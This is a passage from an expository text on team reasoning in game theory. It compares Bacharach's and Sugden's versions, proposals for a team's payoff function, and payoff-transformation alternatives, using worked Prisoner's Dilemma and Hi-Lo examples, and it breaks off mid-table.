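In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the natural plan for a team is that each player cooperates if she identifies with the team. A player who doesn't identify with the team will defect, because defecting is dominant for her. The last column uses payoffs 10, 8, 6 and 0, with U as the average.

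| Who identifies | Probability | What happens | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | ω² | Both cooperate | uC = 8 |
| One | 2ω(1 − ω) | One cooperates, one defects | uF = 5 |
| Neither | (1 − ω)² | Both defect | uD = 6 |

The expected value of the plan is therefore

ω²uC + 2ω(1 − ω)uF + (1 − ω)²uD.

The main alternative is that players defect even if they identify, which gives uD for certain. Subtracting uD from the value of the first plan leaves

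ω[ω(uC + uD − 2uF) − 2(uD − uF)].

Cooperating is the better plan when this is positive. For any ω above zero, that depends on the expression in square brackets.

If one-sided defection is at least as good for the team as mutual defection (uF ≥ uD), the expression in brackets is zero or more when ω is 0 and equals uC − uD, which is positive, when ω is 1. It changes at a constant rate in between, so it is positive for every ω above zero. A team reasoner should then cooperate however unlikely it is that the other player identifies.

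If uD is greater than uF, cooperating is better only when ω exceeds

ω* = 2(uD − uF)/(uC + uD − 2uF).

Gold and Sugden give the same threshold on a scale where uC is 1 and uD is 0. In the running example, the threshold is 2(6 − 5)/(8 + 6 − 10), or 1/2. If eight people in ten identify, the plan to cooperate has an expected U of 6.96, which is more than the 6 from mutual defection. If only three in ten do, its expected U is 5.76, so the team should defect. The threshold rises as one-sided defection does more damage to the team and falls as mutual cooperation becomes more valuable.

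A lopsided plan, in which Player 1 cooperates if she identifies and Player 2 defects regardless, is worth ωuF + (1 − ω)uD. When uD is greater than uF, this is worse than having both defect. When uF is at least uD, the team does better if Player 2 also cooperates whenever she identifies. The best plan therefore always treats the two players alike.

A player who does this calculation already knows that she identifies, so it may seem odd that she gives her own identification a probability of only ω. If she treated it as certain, she would value the plan at ωuC + (1 − ω)uF, and the threshold in the running example would fall from 1/2 to 1/3. With ω at 0.4, she would expect the plan to cooperate to yield a U of 6.2, more than the 6 from mutual defection. But averaged over all the pairs who might meet, the same plan yields a U of only 5.84. The figures differ because an average over team reasoners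 counts each successful pair of team reasoners twice, once for each member. Bacharach's model averages over pairs. That is consistent with treating the pair as the agent, but it requires a team reasoner to value the plan as if she didn't yet know her own frame.

### Cooperating with a known defector

A circumspect team reasoner can end up with the worst payoff in the game. If ω is 0.8 in the running example, she cooperates, and one time in five she meets a defector and gets 0. Gold notes that this happens to cooperators in the experiments Bacharach wanted to explain. The team reasoner had good odds, though the pair would have done better to defect if she had known the other player would.

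With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a team reasoner cooperates even when she thinks the other player is very unlikely to. Taking averages again, uC is 3, uF is 2.5 and uD is 1. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 loses 1 by cooperating, since she gets 0 instead of 1, but Player 2 gains 4, since she gets 5 instead of 1, so the average rises from 1 to 2.5. In the running example, Player 1 loses 6 by cooperating with a defector and Player 2 gains only 4, so the average falls. Gold and Colman, who use the sum of the payoffs instead of the average, conclude that a team reasoner in the game with the lower payoffs will cooperate even if ω is zero.

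If Player 1 is sure that Player 2 doesn't identify with the group, she no longer needs probabilities. Bacharach called her reasoning restricted team reasoning. The members of the team know who is outside it and choose the best combination of their own actions, taking the outsiders' actions as given. For example, if five people share a flat and two never clean, the other three divide the cleaning in the way that is best for all five. Donald Regan's cooperative utilitarians reason in the same way about what is best for all of humanity, or perhaps for every being that can feel.

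Restricted reasoning is the limiting case of circumspect reasoning in which each person's probability of identifying with the group is known to be either 0 or 1. In a two-person Prisoner's Dilemma, when Player 2 is known to defect, Player 1 cooperates if uF is greater than uD and defects if it is smaller.

Gold explains that Bacharach preferred the circumspect form because people often don't know who identifies, or what those who don't identify will do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is clear that those who don't identify will defect, since individual reasoning leads to defection. In Hi-Lo, individual reasoning doesn't lead to any particular action, so premise 4 can't be applied without an assumption about how individual reasoners choose.

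Bacharach could defend a player who knowingly gives a defector 5 and keeps nothing, though many people will feel she has made a mistake. A team reasoner aims to raise U, and she has raised it. He thought group identification might even explain why members of nationalist movements are ready to die for their cause. But the result that she should cooperate with a known defector depends on defining U as the sum or average of the payoffs. Bacharach left open how a team ranks one-sided defection against mutual defection, and a team that cared enough about fairness could rank mutual defection higher. Robert Sugden rejects the result and builds his version of the theory to rule it out.

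### What the model predicts

If uF is at least uD, or if ω is above the threshold, everyone who identifies with the group cooperates and everyone else defects. The model then predicts the mixture of cooperation and defection that experimenters find in one-shot games. Bacharach thought it also explains why people disagree so firmly about which choice is rational, since both sides are right about the problem as they see it.

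This success is less impressive than it looks, because nobody observes ω directly. If 45 per cent of players cooperate, a defender of the theory can set ω at 0.45, and if 30 per cent cooperate in the next experiment, she can set it at 0.3. The students who cooperated in some of the Nottingham games and defected in others also fit the theory, since a player may frame each game afresh. Smerilli records that in 1999 Bacharach called his failure to explain where the probabilities come from "an important lacuna".

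When uD is greater than uF, team reasoners defect if there are too few of them, so the cooperation rate should be either zero or at least ω*. If the payoffs are 10, 8, 6 and 0 and U is the players' average payoff, a cooperation rate of a third should be impossible. Gächter and colleagues ran a very similar game with payoffs of 600, 500, 400 and 40, for which the threshold is about 0.62. A third of the students and about half of the online workers cooperated, both below the threshold. If the money amounts represent what the players wanted, at least one of the model's assumptions is wrong for that game.

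A defender of Bacharach's theory can drop the assumption that U is the average of the players' payoffs. The average puts uF at 320 in that game. If the team instead valued one-sided defection at 375, still below the 400 for mutual defection, the threshold for ω would drop to a third and the students' choices would fit. But nobody observes U either, so it is as easy to choose U to match the data as it is to choose ω. Smerilli's proposal would limit this freedom somewhat by deriving ω from the payoffs. However, the formula from her worked example gives ω = 1/3 in the running example, where team reasoners need at least 1/2. Combined with circumspect reasoning and an average U, it would therefore predict that nobody cooperates.

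A stricter test would be to fix U in advance, estimate ω from one game and use it to predict choices in another that should prompt the "we" frame equally often. Researchers can also try to raise ω by making players feel part of a group before they choose.

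## Why does Sugden make team reasoning depend on assurance?

In the simplest form of team reasoning, a player who cooperates can count on the other to cooperate too, because the argument applies only when it is common knowledge that both identify with the pair. Bacharach's circumspect form lacks this guarantee and can lead a player to cooperate even when she is almost certain the other will defect. Gold and Sugden note that many people understand team reasoning as reciprocal, with each member doing her part on the understanding that the others will do theirs. Sugden (2003), in *The logic of team reasoning*, made that understanding a condition of the reasoning itself, so that a player acts as a team member only if she has assurance that the others have endorsed the same principle.

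### Endorsing a way of reasoning

Bacharach thought that team reasoning was valid, so anyone who identifies with a group and wants to maximize its U ought to accept the conclusion. Sugden claims only that many people endorse team reasoning. He treats it as a rule of inference within a "logic", by which he means an internally consistent set of axioms and rules of inference. Someone who endorses a logic accepts whatever follows within it, but a theorist can describe the logic without deciding whether its rules are valid.

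A player therefore chooses whether to be a team reasoner. Karpus and Gold explain that, in Sugden's view, nobody can judge this choice instrumentally rational or irrational, because instrumental reasoning can't begin until there is an agent with a goal. They add that Sugden can still accept much of Bacharach's account of frames, since a player has to see the game as a problem for "us" before she can use team reasoning.

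Without the assumption of validity, the simple schema no longer provides assurance. If every rational person could see that the schema was valid, Player 1 could rely on a rational Player 2 to follow it. But if it is only a rule that people may or may not endorse, Player 2 could be rational, identify with the pair and still reason in some other way. Player 1 therefore needs separate grounds for thinking that Player 2 has endorsed it.

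### Reason to believe

Sugden describes those grounds using a concept from the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 work on conventions, which Sugden later developed with Robin Cubitt. A person has reason to believe a proposition if she can infer it from propositions she accepts as true, using rules of inference she accepts as valid. There is common reason to believe it in a group if each member has reason to believe it, each has reason to believe that every member has reason to believe it, and so on. Common reason to believe has the same layers as common knowledge, but the proposition can be false.

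Common reason to believe causes trouble when it concerns what the players will choose. Suppose Player 1 starts from the premise that there is common reason to believe that both players will cooperate. She then has reason to believe that she herself will cooperate, but she is still trying to decide whether to do so.

Sugden avoids this with reciprocal reason to believe, which leaves out what each player believes about herself. If there is reciprocal reason to believe that the players will cooperate, each has reason to believe that the other will. Each also has reason to believe that the other has reason to expect cooperation from her, and so on. Suppose two people have played the Prisoner's Dilemma many times and have always cooperated. Each can infer from experience that the other will cooperate again and expects her to do the same. Each can still ask whether she should cooperate this time.

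### The schema

With S as the group, U as its payoff function and A as a profile, the argument for one member is:

1. I belong to S.
2. I identify with S, and I acknowledge that its objective is U.
3. There is reciprocal reason to believe that premise 2 is true of every member of S.
4. There is reciprocal reason to believe that every member of S endorses mutually assured team reasoning and acts on it.
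5. There is common reason to believe that A gives a higher U than any other profile.

So I should choose my part of A.

Premise 1 is the same as in the simple schema, but premise 2 differs subtly. Sugden's player "acknowledges" U as the group's objective, whereas Bacharach's team reasoner wants U to be as high as possible, and so has a reason to raise it even if nobody else is trying to. Sugden's player is ready to do her part in joint action towards the objective, but she needn't want to pursue it alone.

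Premise 3 gives Player 1 reason to think that Player 2 also sees the two of them as a team with this objective. Premise 4 is needed because Player 2 might see them as such a team and still not use this form of reasoning. Premise 5 can refer to common reason to believe because it concerns only which profile is best, not what anyone will choose.

Player 1 can infer that Player 2 will cooperate, even though this is not one of the premises. By premise 3, she has reason to believe that Player 2 identifies with the pair. The further layers of premises 3 and 4 give her reason to believe that Player 2 has the same assurance about her, and by premise 5 they have the same best profile. Player 2 can therefore complete the same argument, and by premise 4 Player 1 has reason to believe that Player 2 will act on it. Since Player 1 has endorsed the schema herself, she cooperates too.

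### Why the schema can refer to itself

Premise 4 mentions the schema it belongs to, which looks circular. Gold and Sugden answer with the example of an international treaty that takes effect only when enough states, say thirty, have ratified it. A state that ratifies early commits itself immediately, but it doesn't have to do anything until twenty-nine others have ratified too. The treaty refers to its own ratification, but it is still clear what each state has agreed to. A player who endorses mutually assured team reasoning likewise makes a commitment on her own, and it doesn't require her to act until she has assurance that the others have made it too.

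Premise 4 also avoids the vicious circle in Hi-Lo, because Player 2 may have committed herself to this kind of reasoning long before the two players met. But people usually endorse a way of reasoning in private, unlike states, which ratify treaties in public, where anyone can count the ratifications. Player 1 therefore has to rely on indirect evidence of Player 2's commitment.

### Where assurance comes from

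One source of assurance is a public act of commitment of the kind Margaret Gilbert described. Another is long experience of a practice. Gold and Sugden's example is a population in which people generally give directions to strangers who ask. Someone who has often seen this might take it as evidence that others identify with the group, share its objective and endorse team reasoning. She would then have assurance, but would still have to decide whether to reason that way herself.

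Gilbert thinks that members of a plural subject are obliged to uphold its commitments. Sugden argues in his 2003 paper that assurance can exist even when nobody is obliged to act on team reasoning. If people reliably give directions, a lost visitor has reason to expect help whether or not anyone owes it to her.

This gives an everyday answer to Roth's question about what entitles a team reasoner to believe that others are team reasoners too. However, premise 4 is about how people reason, and their behaviour alone can't establish that. A practice of giving directions shows that people help, but they might do so out of kindness or habit. Seeing others cooperate is therefore better evidence that they will cooperate again than that they endorse the schema.

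### The Prisoner's Dilemma with and without assurance

In the running example, with U again the average payoff, a player cooperates if she has endorsed the schema and has assurance about the other player. Without assurance, premise 3 or premise 4 fails, and the schema supports neither cooperating nor defecting. A player who then falls back on individual reasoning will defect.

Gold and Colman suggest that Sugden's players team reason only with full assurance, which in Bacharach's terms means that ω is 1 and everyone is certain to identify with the group. In *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, Sugden (2014) requires only "adequate" assurance, which sounds less strict, but he gives no threshold. The table uses Gold and Colman's reading.

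| What Player 1 believes about Player 2 | Bacharach's team reasoner | Sugden's team reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly a team reasoner | Cooperates (U of 8 against 6) | Cooperates |
| 80 per cent likely to be one | Cooperates (expected U of 6.96 against 6) | Has no team conclusion, so defects as an individual |
| 30 per cent likely to be one | Defects (expected U of 5.76 against 6) | Has no team conclusion, so defects as an individual |
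| Certainly not one | Defects (U of 5 against 6) | Has no team conclusion, so defects as an individual |

Their actions differ only in the second row. In the last two rows both defect, Bacharach's team reasoner because defecting is best for the pair and Sugden's because it is best for her. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they would differ in every row except the first, since Bacharach's team reasoner would cooperate even with a certain defector.

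Assurance doesn't fully protect Player 1 from exploitation. She can have good reason to believe that Player 2 will cooperate and still be wrong, in which case she cooperates and gets 0. Sugden's condition only stops her from cooperating when she knows, or has good reason to suspect, that Player 2 won't.

Requiring assurance also makes cooperation between anonymous strangers harder to explain. When three to six people in ten cooperate in a one-shot experiment, a player with accurate beliefs can't be close to certain that the others will cooperate. Sugden could reply that people carry over expectations from everyday practices in which nearly everyone does their part. Many cooperators in the laboratory would then be overconfident about their partners, and an experimenter could check this by asking them what they expect.

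### From a team payoff to mutual benefit

The team in the 2003 schema still maximises U, which can mean a low payoff for one player, and assurance alone doesn't protect her from that. Suppose we change the running example so that Player 2 gets 30, instead of 10, by defecting on a cooperator. If U is the average payoff, it is highest, at 15, when Player 1 cooperates and Player 2 defects. Player 1 can be fully assured that Player 2 will do her part, because that part is to defect. The schema then leads Player 1 to accept 0 when she could have guaranteed herself 6 by defecting.

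From 2011, Sugden moved away from the idea of a team objective. Gold and Colman report that he reinterpreted "What is it rational for us to do?" as a question about the terms each player could rationally agree to if all could be sure that everyone would keep the agreement. In 2014 Sugden argued that benefiting a team as a single entity is different from benefiting each of its members. Ranking every outcome for the team requires weighing one member's gains against another's losses, and he wanted an account of cooperation that didn't require this.

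Sugden replaced maximising U with the idea of a mutually beneficial practice. A player's maximin payoff is the most she can guarantee herself whatever the others do. In a two-player game, a profile is a mutually beneficial practice if it gives each player more than her maximin payoff. Sugden reasons that whatever a player can secure regardless of the others can't be a product of cooperation, an idea he links to Thomas Hobbes's state of nature.

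In the running example, defecting guarantees at least 6 and cooperating guarantees only 0, so the maximin payoff is 6. Mutual cooperation passes the test because each player gets 8. Mutual defection fails because each gets exactly 6, and one-sided defection fails because the cooperator gets 0. The test also fits the earlier judgment about Hawk–Dove, where it seemed strange to say that a hawk and a dove were acting together. Each player can guarantee herself 0 by playing dove. Two doves get 2 each, but a dove who meets a hawk gets only the 0 she could guarantee herself.

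Sugden's reason for not using the result of individually rational play as the benchmark comes from ordinary trade. Suppose a baker hands over a loaf, and the customer can pay or run. Running would usually leave her worse off, since she might be caught and could hardly go back to the shop, so two self-interested people would complete the sale. Cooperating therefore gains them nothing compared with what self-interest would achieve, but both gain compared with not trading, and Sugden thinks they can make the exchange with the joint intention that both should benefit. He continues this line of thought in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), whose title he describes as expressing an understanding of economic life as cooperation for mutual benefit.

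With more than two players, the maximin test isn't enough, so Sugden also requires that every subgroup benefit from the participation of the rest. For example, three drivers are stuck in the same snowdrift, and if anyone digs a way out, all three can use it. Escaping is worth 4 to each driver, and digging takes away a total of 6, split equally among the diggers. If two dig and the third waits, the diggers get 1 each and the third gets 4. This passes the maximin test, because each driver gets more than the 0 she could guarantee herself by waiting. It fails the second test, because the two diggers would get at least 1 each whatever the third driver did. Only the profile in which all three dig, for 2 each, passes both tests.

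A player who endorses the revised schema does her part of a profile on three conditions:

1. There is common reason to believe that the profile is a mutually beneficial practice.
2. There is reciprocal reason to believe that each player will do her part of it.
3. There is reciprocal reason to believe that each player endorses the schema and acts on it.

She may depart from her part only if doing so is certain to leave everyone at least as well off.

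Sugden keeps the third condition, even for players who already expect each other to do their parts, because of a game about trust. Player A can keep her money, leaving both players with 0, or send it to Player B. If B returns a share, both get 2. If B keeps everything, B gets 5 and A loses 1. If B followed a rule of doing one's part whenever others do theirs, B would return a share without considering why A sent the money. Sugden wants to say that B is repaying A's trust, so B must have reason to think that A was taking part in a joint action.

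Gold and Colman think the new language is partly rhetorical. One could still write a team payoff function and add mutual benefit as a constraint on it. They seem right about the benchmark, but the second condition makes a larger difference, because players using the schema now take the expected profile as given instead of looking for the best one.

### Why "low" now qualifies

In Hi-Lo, either action gives a player 0 if the other chooses differently, so Sugden sets the maximin payoff at 0. Matching on high gives each player 2 and matching on low gives each 1, so both are mutually beneficial practices. This would still be true if players could randomise, because choosing high with probability 1/3 guarantees an average of 2/3, less than 1. If two people have reason to expect each other to choose low, the schema leads them both to choose low.

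Gold and Colman object that the theory has lost the advantage of predicting the best outcome as the only solution, and they leave this version out of their analysis. The loss is serious, since explaining why people choose high was one of the main reasons for introducing team reasoning. However, the theory keeps that advantage in some games. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 0, a hunter can guarantee herself 7 by hunting hare. Two hare hunters get only 7 each, so hunting the stag together is the only mutually beneficial practice.

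Sugden accepts the result in Hi-Lo because he thinks real cooperation often means following conventions that nobody could work out by reasoning. Drivers have many informal customs about who gives way to whom. A newcomer can learn them and see that everyone benefits, but she couldn't derive them from the problem of managing traffic, and they may not be the best possible. Sugden imagines a million road users following one priority rule when engineers can show that another would be slightly better for everyone. He thinks it would be odd to deny that these drivers are cooperating, and people who refused to join any practice but the best would rarely cooperate at all.

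This is a good reason to count an imperfect practice as cooperation, but it doesn't explain how people choose when there is no practice to follow. Two strangers playing Hi-Lo for the first time can see at once which outcome is better. Under the revised schema, they can't act on this until each has a separate reason to expect the other to choose high. Under the 2003 schema, each needs only assurance that the other is a team reasoner with the same objective, because the payoffs then determine which profile to choose.

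## What does the team want?

A team reasoner does her part of the profile with the highest U, so the theory makes no predictions until we specify how U depends on the players' payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 10, 8, 6 and 0, almost any reasonable U ranks mutual cooperation first. The choice of U matters more when one player has more to gain than the other, as in a game that Karpus and Gold use.

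| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is still dominant for both players, and both still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The game is lopsided only because Player 1 gets 5 for defecting on a cooperator, while Player 2 gets 3 for doing the same. Four proposals about the team's goal give three different answers in this game.

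### Four proposals for one lopsided game

Bacharach's minimum condition, which uses an idea from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is that a team prefers one outcome to another if it makes some player better off and nobody worse off. Gold points out that Bacharach meant this as a hypothesis about real teams, which experiments could overturn, and that he placed no conceptual limits on what a team might want. He expected teams to care about fairness as well, and Sugden notes that Bacharach mentioned John Nash's theory of bargaining as one possible source of principles.

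In the lopsided game, the Pareto condition rules out mutual defection, because mutual cooperation is better for both players. It can't rank the other three outcomes, since any move between them helps one player and hurts the other. Player 1 therefore can't tell whether her part is to cooperate or to defect.

Adding or averaging the payoffs does produce a ranking. Bacharach used the average as an example in 1999, and Gold describes a presumption in later work that teams maximise it. The sum is 4 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 3 if only Player 2 defects and 5 if only Player 1 does. By this ranking, the team's best plan is for Player 1 to defect while Player 2 cooperates. Player 2 then gets 0, although she could have guaranteed herself 1 by defecting.

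Player 2 loses under this plan, and Player 1 can't give Player 2 any of her 5 afterwards. Sharing would make the plan look less harsh, but Karpus and Radzvilas note that if the players could share their gains, the game would have to list sharing among their actions.

An outcome passes Sugden's test if each player gets more than her maximin payoff. He chose that baseline because a player doesn't need cooperation to get what she can secure alone. Each player can guarantee herself 1, so only mutual cooperation passes. The size of each player's gain doesn't matter, so an outcome can pass even if one player gets slightly more than her maximin payoff and the other gets far more. Sugden deliberately set no condition on how the players divide the gains. He thought the test could include a minimum standard of fairness, but he didn't propose one.

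Karpus and Radzvilas measure the amount of benefit that the players have in common. Karpus and Gold describe an early version, which takes three steps:

1. Rescale each player's payoffs so that her worst outcome in the game is 0 and her best is 100.
2. Subtract her maximin payoff on the new scale.
3. Take the smaller of the two players' results as the mutual advantage.

In the lopsided game, Player 1's payoff of 2 from mutual cooperation becomes 40 and her maximin payoff of 1 becomes 20, so mutual cooperation gives her an advantage of 20. Player 2's payoff of 2 becomes about 67 and her maximin payoff becomes about 33, so her advantage is 33. The mutual advantage is 20, because Player 2's other 13 units benefit only her. Mutual defection gives neither player any advantage, and one-sided defection leaves the cooperator below her maximin payoff.

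The published version measures each player's progress from a reference payoff r towards her best payoff m:

individual advantage = 100 × (payoff − r)/(m − r).

Mutual advantage is still the smallest individual advantage, but the team now also rejects any outcome that gives a player less than her maximin payoff. In this game r is 1 for both players. Mutual cooperation takes Player 1 a quarter of the way from 1 to 5 and Player 2 half of the way from 1 to 3. Its mutual advantage therefore rises from 20 to 25, but the team's choice stays the same.

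| Player 1, Player 2 | Payoffs | Passes the Pareto condition | Sum | Passes Sugden's test | Mutual advantage (published version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 2, 2 | yes | 4 | yes | 25 |
| cooperate, defect | 0, 3 | yes | 3 | no | none |
| defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | yes | 5 | no | none |
| defect, defect | 1, 1 | no | 2 | no | none |

Karpus and Radzvilas report that their measure selects mutual cooperation in every version of the Prisoner's Dilemma they discuss, including this one. That holds here only if the players can't randomise. If they can, the measure selects a plan in which Player 2 always cooperates and Player 1 defects with probability 1/7. Player 1 then expects about 2.43 and Player 2 about 1.71, and each gets 36 per cent of the way to her best payoff. Player 2 still sacrifices something, since she does worse than under mutual cooperation, but much less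 than she would if the team maximised the sum.

### Where to measure from

The reference payoff could be the worst that a player can get in the game or her maximin payoff. Karpus and Radzvilas use a third possibility in their examples, the worst payoff she can get when both players choose only actions that individual reasoning could justify. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, this is the payoff from mutual defection, which is also the maximin payoff, but in another of their games the two payoffs differ.

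| | Player 2 chooses left | Player 2 chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses up** | 10, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses down** | 9, 0 | 9, 10 |

Player 1 can guarantee herself 9 by choosing down. (Down, right) gives her no more than that, so it fails Sugden's test, and only (up, left) passes. If Karpus and Radzvilas used maximin payoffs as reference points, they would also select (up, left). Individual reasoning could justify any action in this game, so under the third possibility both reference payoffs are 0. (Down, right) then has a mutual advantage of 90, because Player 1 gets 90 per cent of her best payoff and Player 2 gets all of hers, while (up, left) has a mutual advantage of 10. (Down, right) also has the higher total payoff, 19 compared with 11.

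It is hard to believe that two people who saw themselves as a team would choose (up, left), where Player 2 gives up nine points so that Player 1 can gain one. Sugden could reply that (down, right) gives Player 1 nothing she couldn't have got alone, so she has no reason to call it cooperation. That would explain why she might refuse to join in, but it doesn't make (up, left) a sensible goal for a team.

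The published measure is also undefined when one member is indifferent between all the outcomes, because her best payoff then equals her reference payoff and the formula divides by zero. Karpus and Radzvilas conclude that nothing is mutually advantageous for a group that includes her. The others can still act as a smaller team, but the full group has no goal.

### Adding up different people's payoffs

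The objection to (up, left) relies on comparing Player 2's nine points with Player 1's one, which standard game theory doesn't justify. In that theory, payoffs represent how strongly a player prefers one outcome to another, on her own scale. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change her preferences, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature.

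Karpus and Radzvilas show that rescaling the players' payoffs can change which outcome has the highest sum. They start from a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, in which mutual cooperation has a sum of 4 and one-sided defection a sum of 3. They then multiply Player 1's payoffs by three and add 1 to each of Player 2's. Mutual cooperation now gives payoffs of 6 and 3, for a sum of 9, but if Player 1 alone defects, the payoffs are 9 and 1, for a sum of 10. The team's best plan has changed, although neither player's preferences have. Adding 1 raises every sum equally, so the change comes from multiplying by three, which gives Player 1's preferences three times the weight. Anyone who maximises the sum therefore needs a reason to think that one unit of payoff means as much to Player 1 as to Player 2.

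The Pareto condition and Sugden's test don't have this problem, because they compare each player's payoff only with her other payoffs. But they don't give a full ranking. Sugden argues that, outside a very narrow class of games, any U that assigns a value to every profile has to compare one person's payoffs with another's.

Karpus and Radzvilas partly accept this. Their formula gives the same result however one rescales a player's payoffs, but it treats a unit of Player 1's advantage as equal to a unit of Player 2's. They argue that this is legitimate because it compares how far each player has moved towards her own best outcome, not how well off the players are. The distinction is real, but the equal weighting still has odd effects. Suppose Player 1's payoff for defecting on a cooperator in the lopsided game were 101 instead of 5. The mutual advantage of mutual cooperation would fall from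 25 to 1, although both players would get the same payoffs from it as before.

The problem is easy to overlook because experimenters usually state payoffs in pounds or dollars, which are easy to add together. Karpus and Gold point out that such comparisons are harmless if an extra pound is worth as much to one player as to the other. That may be roughly true of two students at the same university, but it is less likely if one of them is behind on her rent. A pair could avoid the comparison by trying to take as much money as possible from the experimenter. U would then measure their total takings, which is a clear enough goal but not the same as what is good for the two of them.

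### When taking turns pays more

Symmetric payoffs don't guarantee that the proposals agree. With payoffs of 20, 8, 6 and 0, the two profiles with one defector tie for the highest sum, so players who can't communicate have no unique plan. The Pareto condition excludes only mutual defection. Sugden's test selects mutual cooperation because it is the only outcome that gives both players more than 6. The measure of mutual advantage also selects mutual cooperation if the players can't randomise.

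If each player can randomise privately, mutual cooperation is no longer the best that the team can do. When both defect with probability p, each expects

8(1 − p)² + 20p(1 − p) + 6p² = 8 + 4p − 6p².

Each player's expected payoff is highest at p = 1/3, where it is about 8.67. This plan is best by the measure of mutual advantage, and also by the sum of payoffs if the team considers only plans that treat the players alike. A group entirely of team reasoners would then defect a third of the time, and an experimenter could easily mistake the defectors for individual reasoners. In general, a small probability of defecting raises the expected payoff exactly when a + d is greater than 2b, which the usual condition on Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs rules out.

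If the game is played twice, the players can take turns defecting. Each can guarantee herself 12 over the two rounds by defecting both times. Cooperating throughout gives each player 16 and taking turns gives each 20, so taking turns is better by the Pareto condition, by the sum and by the measure of mutual advantage. Both pass Sugden's test, and which one the players follow depends on what they have reason to expect of each other. Players who agree to take turns still need a way to settle who defects first.

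Ties can also make a team prefer an outcome that everyone likes less. Karpus and Radzvilas describe a version of Hi-Lo with three options, two that give each player 10 if they match and one that gives 9. If nothing distinguishes the two better options, players who pick one of them at random will match half the time, for an expected payoff of 5, so they would do better to choose the third. The measure can account for this by dividing the mutual advantage of tied outcomes by the number of tied outcomes, which gives 50 for each of the better options and 90 for the third. Karpus and Radzvilas caution that the players may have other ways to break the tie, such as a star printed beside one option. The team's goal should then depend on both the payoffs and the clues its members expect each other to notice.

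### How much freedom this leaves

Theorists have not agreed on what the team's goal is. Karpus and Radzvilas (2014) proposed another function in *Team Reasoning and a Rank-Based Function of Team's Interests* before they developed either version of their measure. *What Is Team Reasoning?* quotes a definition on which a team's preference is a ranking "revealed in the team's decisions". Taken alone, that definition would let a theorist infer U from whatever the players did, so no observation could count against her theory.

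The lopsided game shows how much freedom this gives a defender of the theory. If both players cooperate, she can say they sought mutual advantage. If only Player 1 defects, she can say they maximised the sum, and if both defect, she can say neither identified with the group. An experimenter who fixed U in advance could still learn something by comparing the two roles. If teams maximise the sum, team reasoners should defect as Player 1 and cooperate as Player 2. If teams follow Sugden's test, or the measure of mutual advantage without randomising, team reasoners should cooperate in both roles.

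The dispute doesn't arise in some games. In the Stag Hunt, all four proposals select hunting the stag together, since it is the best outcome for both hunters and the only one that passes Sugden's test. Gold and Colman use the term common-interest games for games in which one outcome is best for everybody, so finding it doesn't require weighing one player's gain against another's loss. Hi-Lo is also a common-interest game. The Pareto condition, the sum and the measure of mutual advantage all select high there, but Sugden's test allows low as well.

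Symmetric Prisoner's Dilemmas that meet the condition on the average of a and d are nearly as safe. The sum, Sugden's test and the measure of mutual advantage all select mutual cooperation, and the Pareto condition permits it. This group includes all the games Gächter and colleagues ran, but not all those Mengel pooled. Colman, Pulford and Rose describe team reasoners as maximising the utility of the group as a whole. Gold notes that the outcomes Colman and colleagues predicted also make everyone better off than a Nash equilibrium would, so their results don't depend on the sum being the right goal.

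Even in these games, the choice of U matters to a circumspect team reasoner, who isn't sure that the other player identifies with the team. With payoffs 10, 8, 6 and 0, a team that judges each outcome by its worse-off member gives one-sided defection a U of 0 instead of the average of 5. It therefore cooperates only if ω, the probability that a player identifies with the team, is above 6/7, compared with 1/2 for a team that maximises the average. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first team cooperates only if ω is above 1/2, whereas the second always cooperates.

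## Can the same cooperation be explained without a team?

Team reasoning explains cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma by treating the team, rather than the individual, as the one who chooses. Most economists would first try a less drastic explanation. Perhaps the players care about something besides the payoffs in the table, such as a fair result. Or perhaps they choose as individuals but predict each other in an unusual way. Any such rival also has to explain why players choose high in Hi-Lo, because team reasoning explains both choices.

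### Binmore's objection

The game theorist Ken Binmore thinks that only "a wrong analysis of the wrong game" could lead a rational player to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. As Gold and Sugden report his argument, a payoff measures whatever governs a player's choices. Defecting is dominant, so Player 1 will defect whatever she believes about Player 2.

Real people sometimes take £8 when they could have had £10. Binmore concludes that they care about something besides money, so the table of money amounts doesn't describe the game they are playing. He thinks the analyst should find the payoffs that do govern their choices and then apply ordinary game theory, a method called payoff transformation. Amartya Sen proposed an early version in the 1970s, in which a moral person chooses among several preference orderings, some of them unselfish, and then acts on the chosen one as an individual.

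Gold and Sugden accept that payoffs show what players want and that rational players pursue what they want, but they reject the assumption that the agent must be an individual. They read the table as showing what each player wants if she sees herself as an individual agent, and they agree with Binmore that such a player should defect. A player who sees the pair as the agent is guided by U instead, so her payoffs change too, but only because the agent has changed.

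Petersson (2016), in *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality*, agrees with Binmore that a pair choosing among the four outcomes as one agent is not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The same is true of two prisoners who have exchanged enforceable promises. But Petersson distinguishes the two cases because promises and sanctions change what each individual wants, while team reasoning can leave individual preferences unchanged.

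Much of this disagreement is about what "payoff" means. If payoffs are by definition whatever governs choice, nobody can rationally cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and whenever someone does cooperate, the payoff table must have been wrong. But this definition doesn't tell us what the correct payoffs are, so Binmore's method still needs a believable set of individual preferences that leads, by ordinary reasoning, to the choices people make.

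### Caring about the other player

The obvious candidate is concern for the other player. Suppose each player gives weight λ to her own payoff and 1 − λ to the other's, a standard device that Gold and Colman also use. A λ of 1 is complete selfishness, 0 is complete altruism and 1/2 is equal concern. In the running example, Player 1 then values the outcomes like this:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
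|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 8 | 10(1 − λ) |
| **Player 1 defects** | 10λ | 6 |

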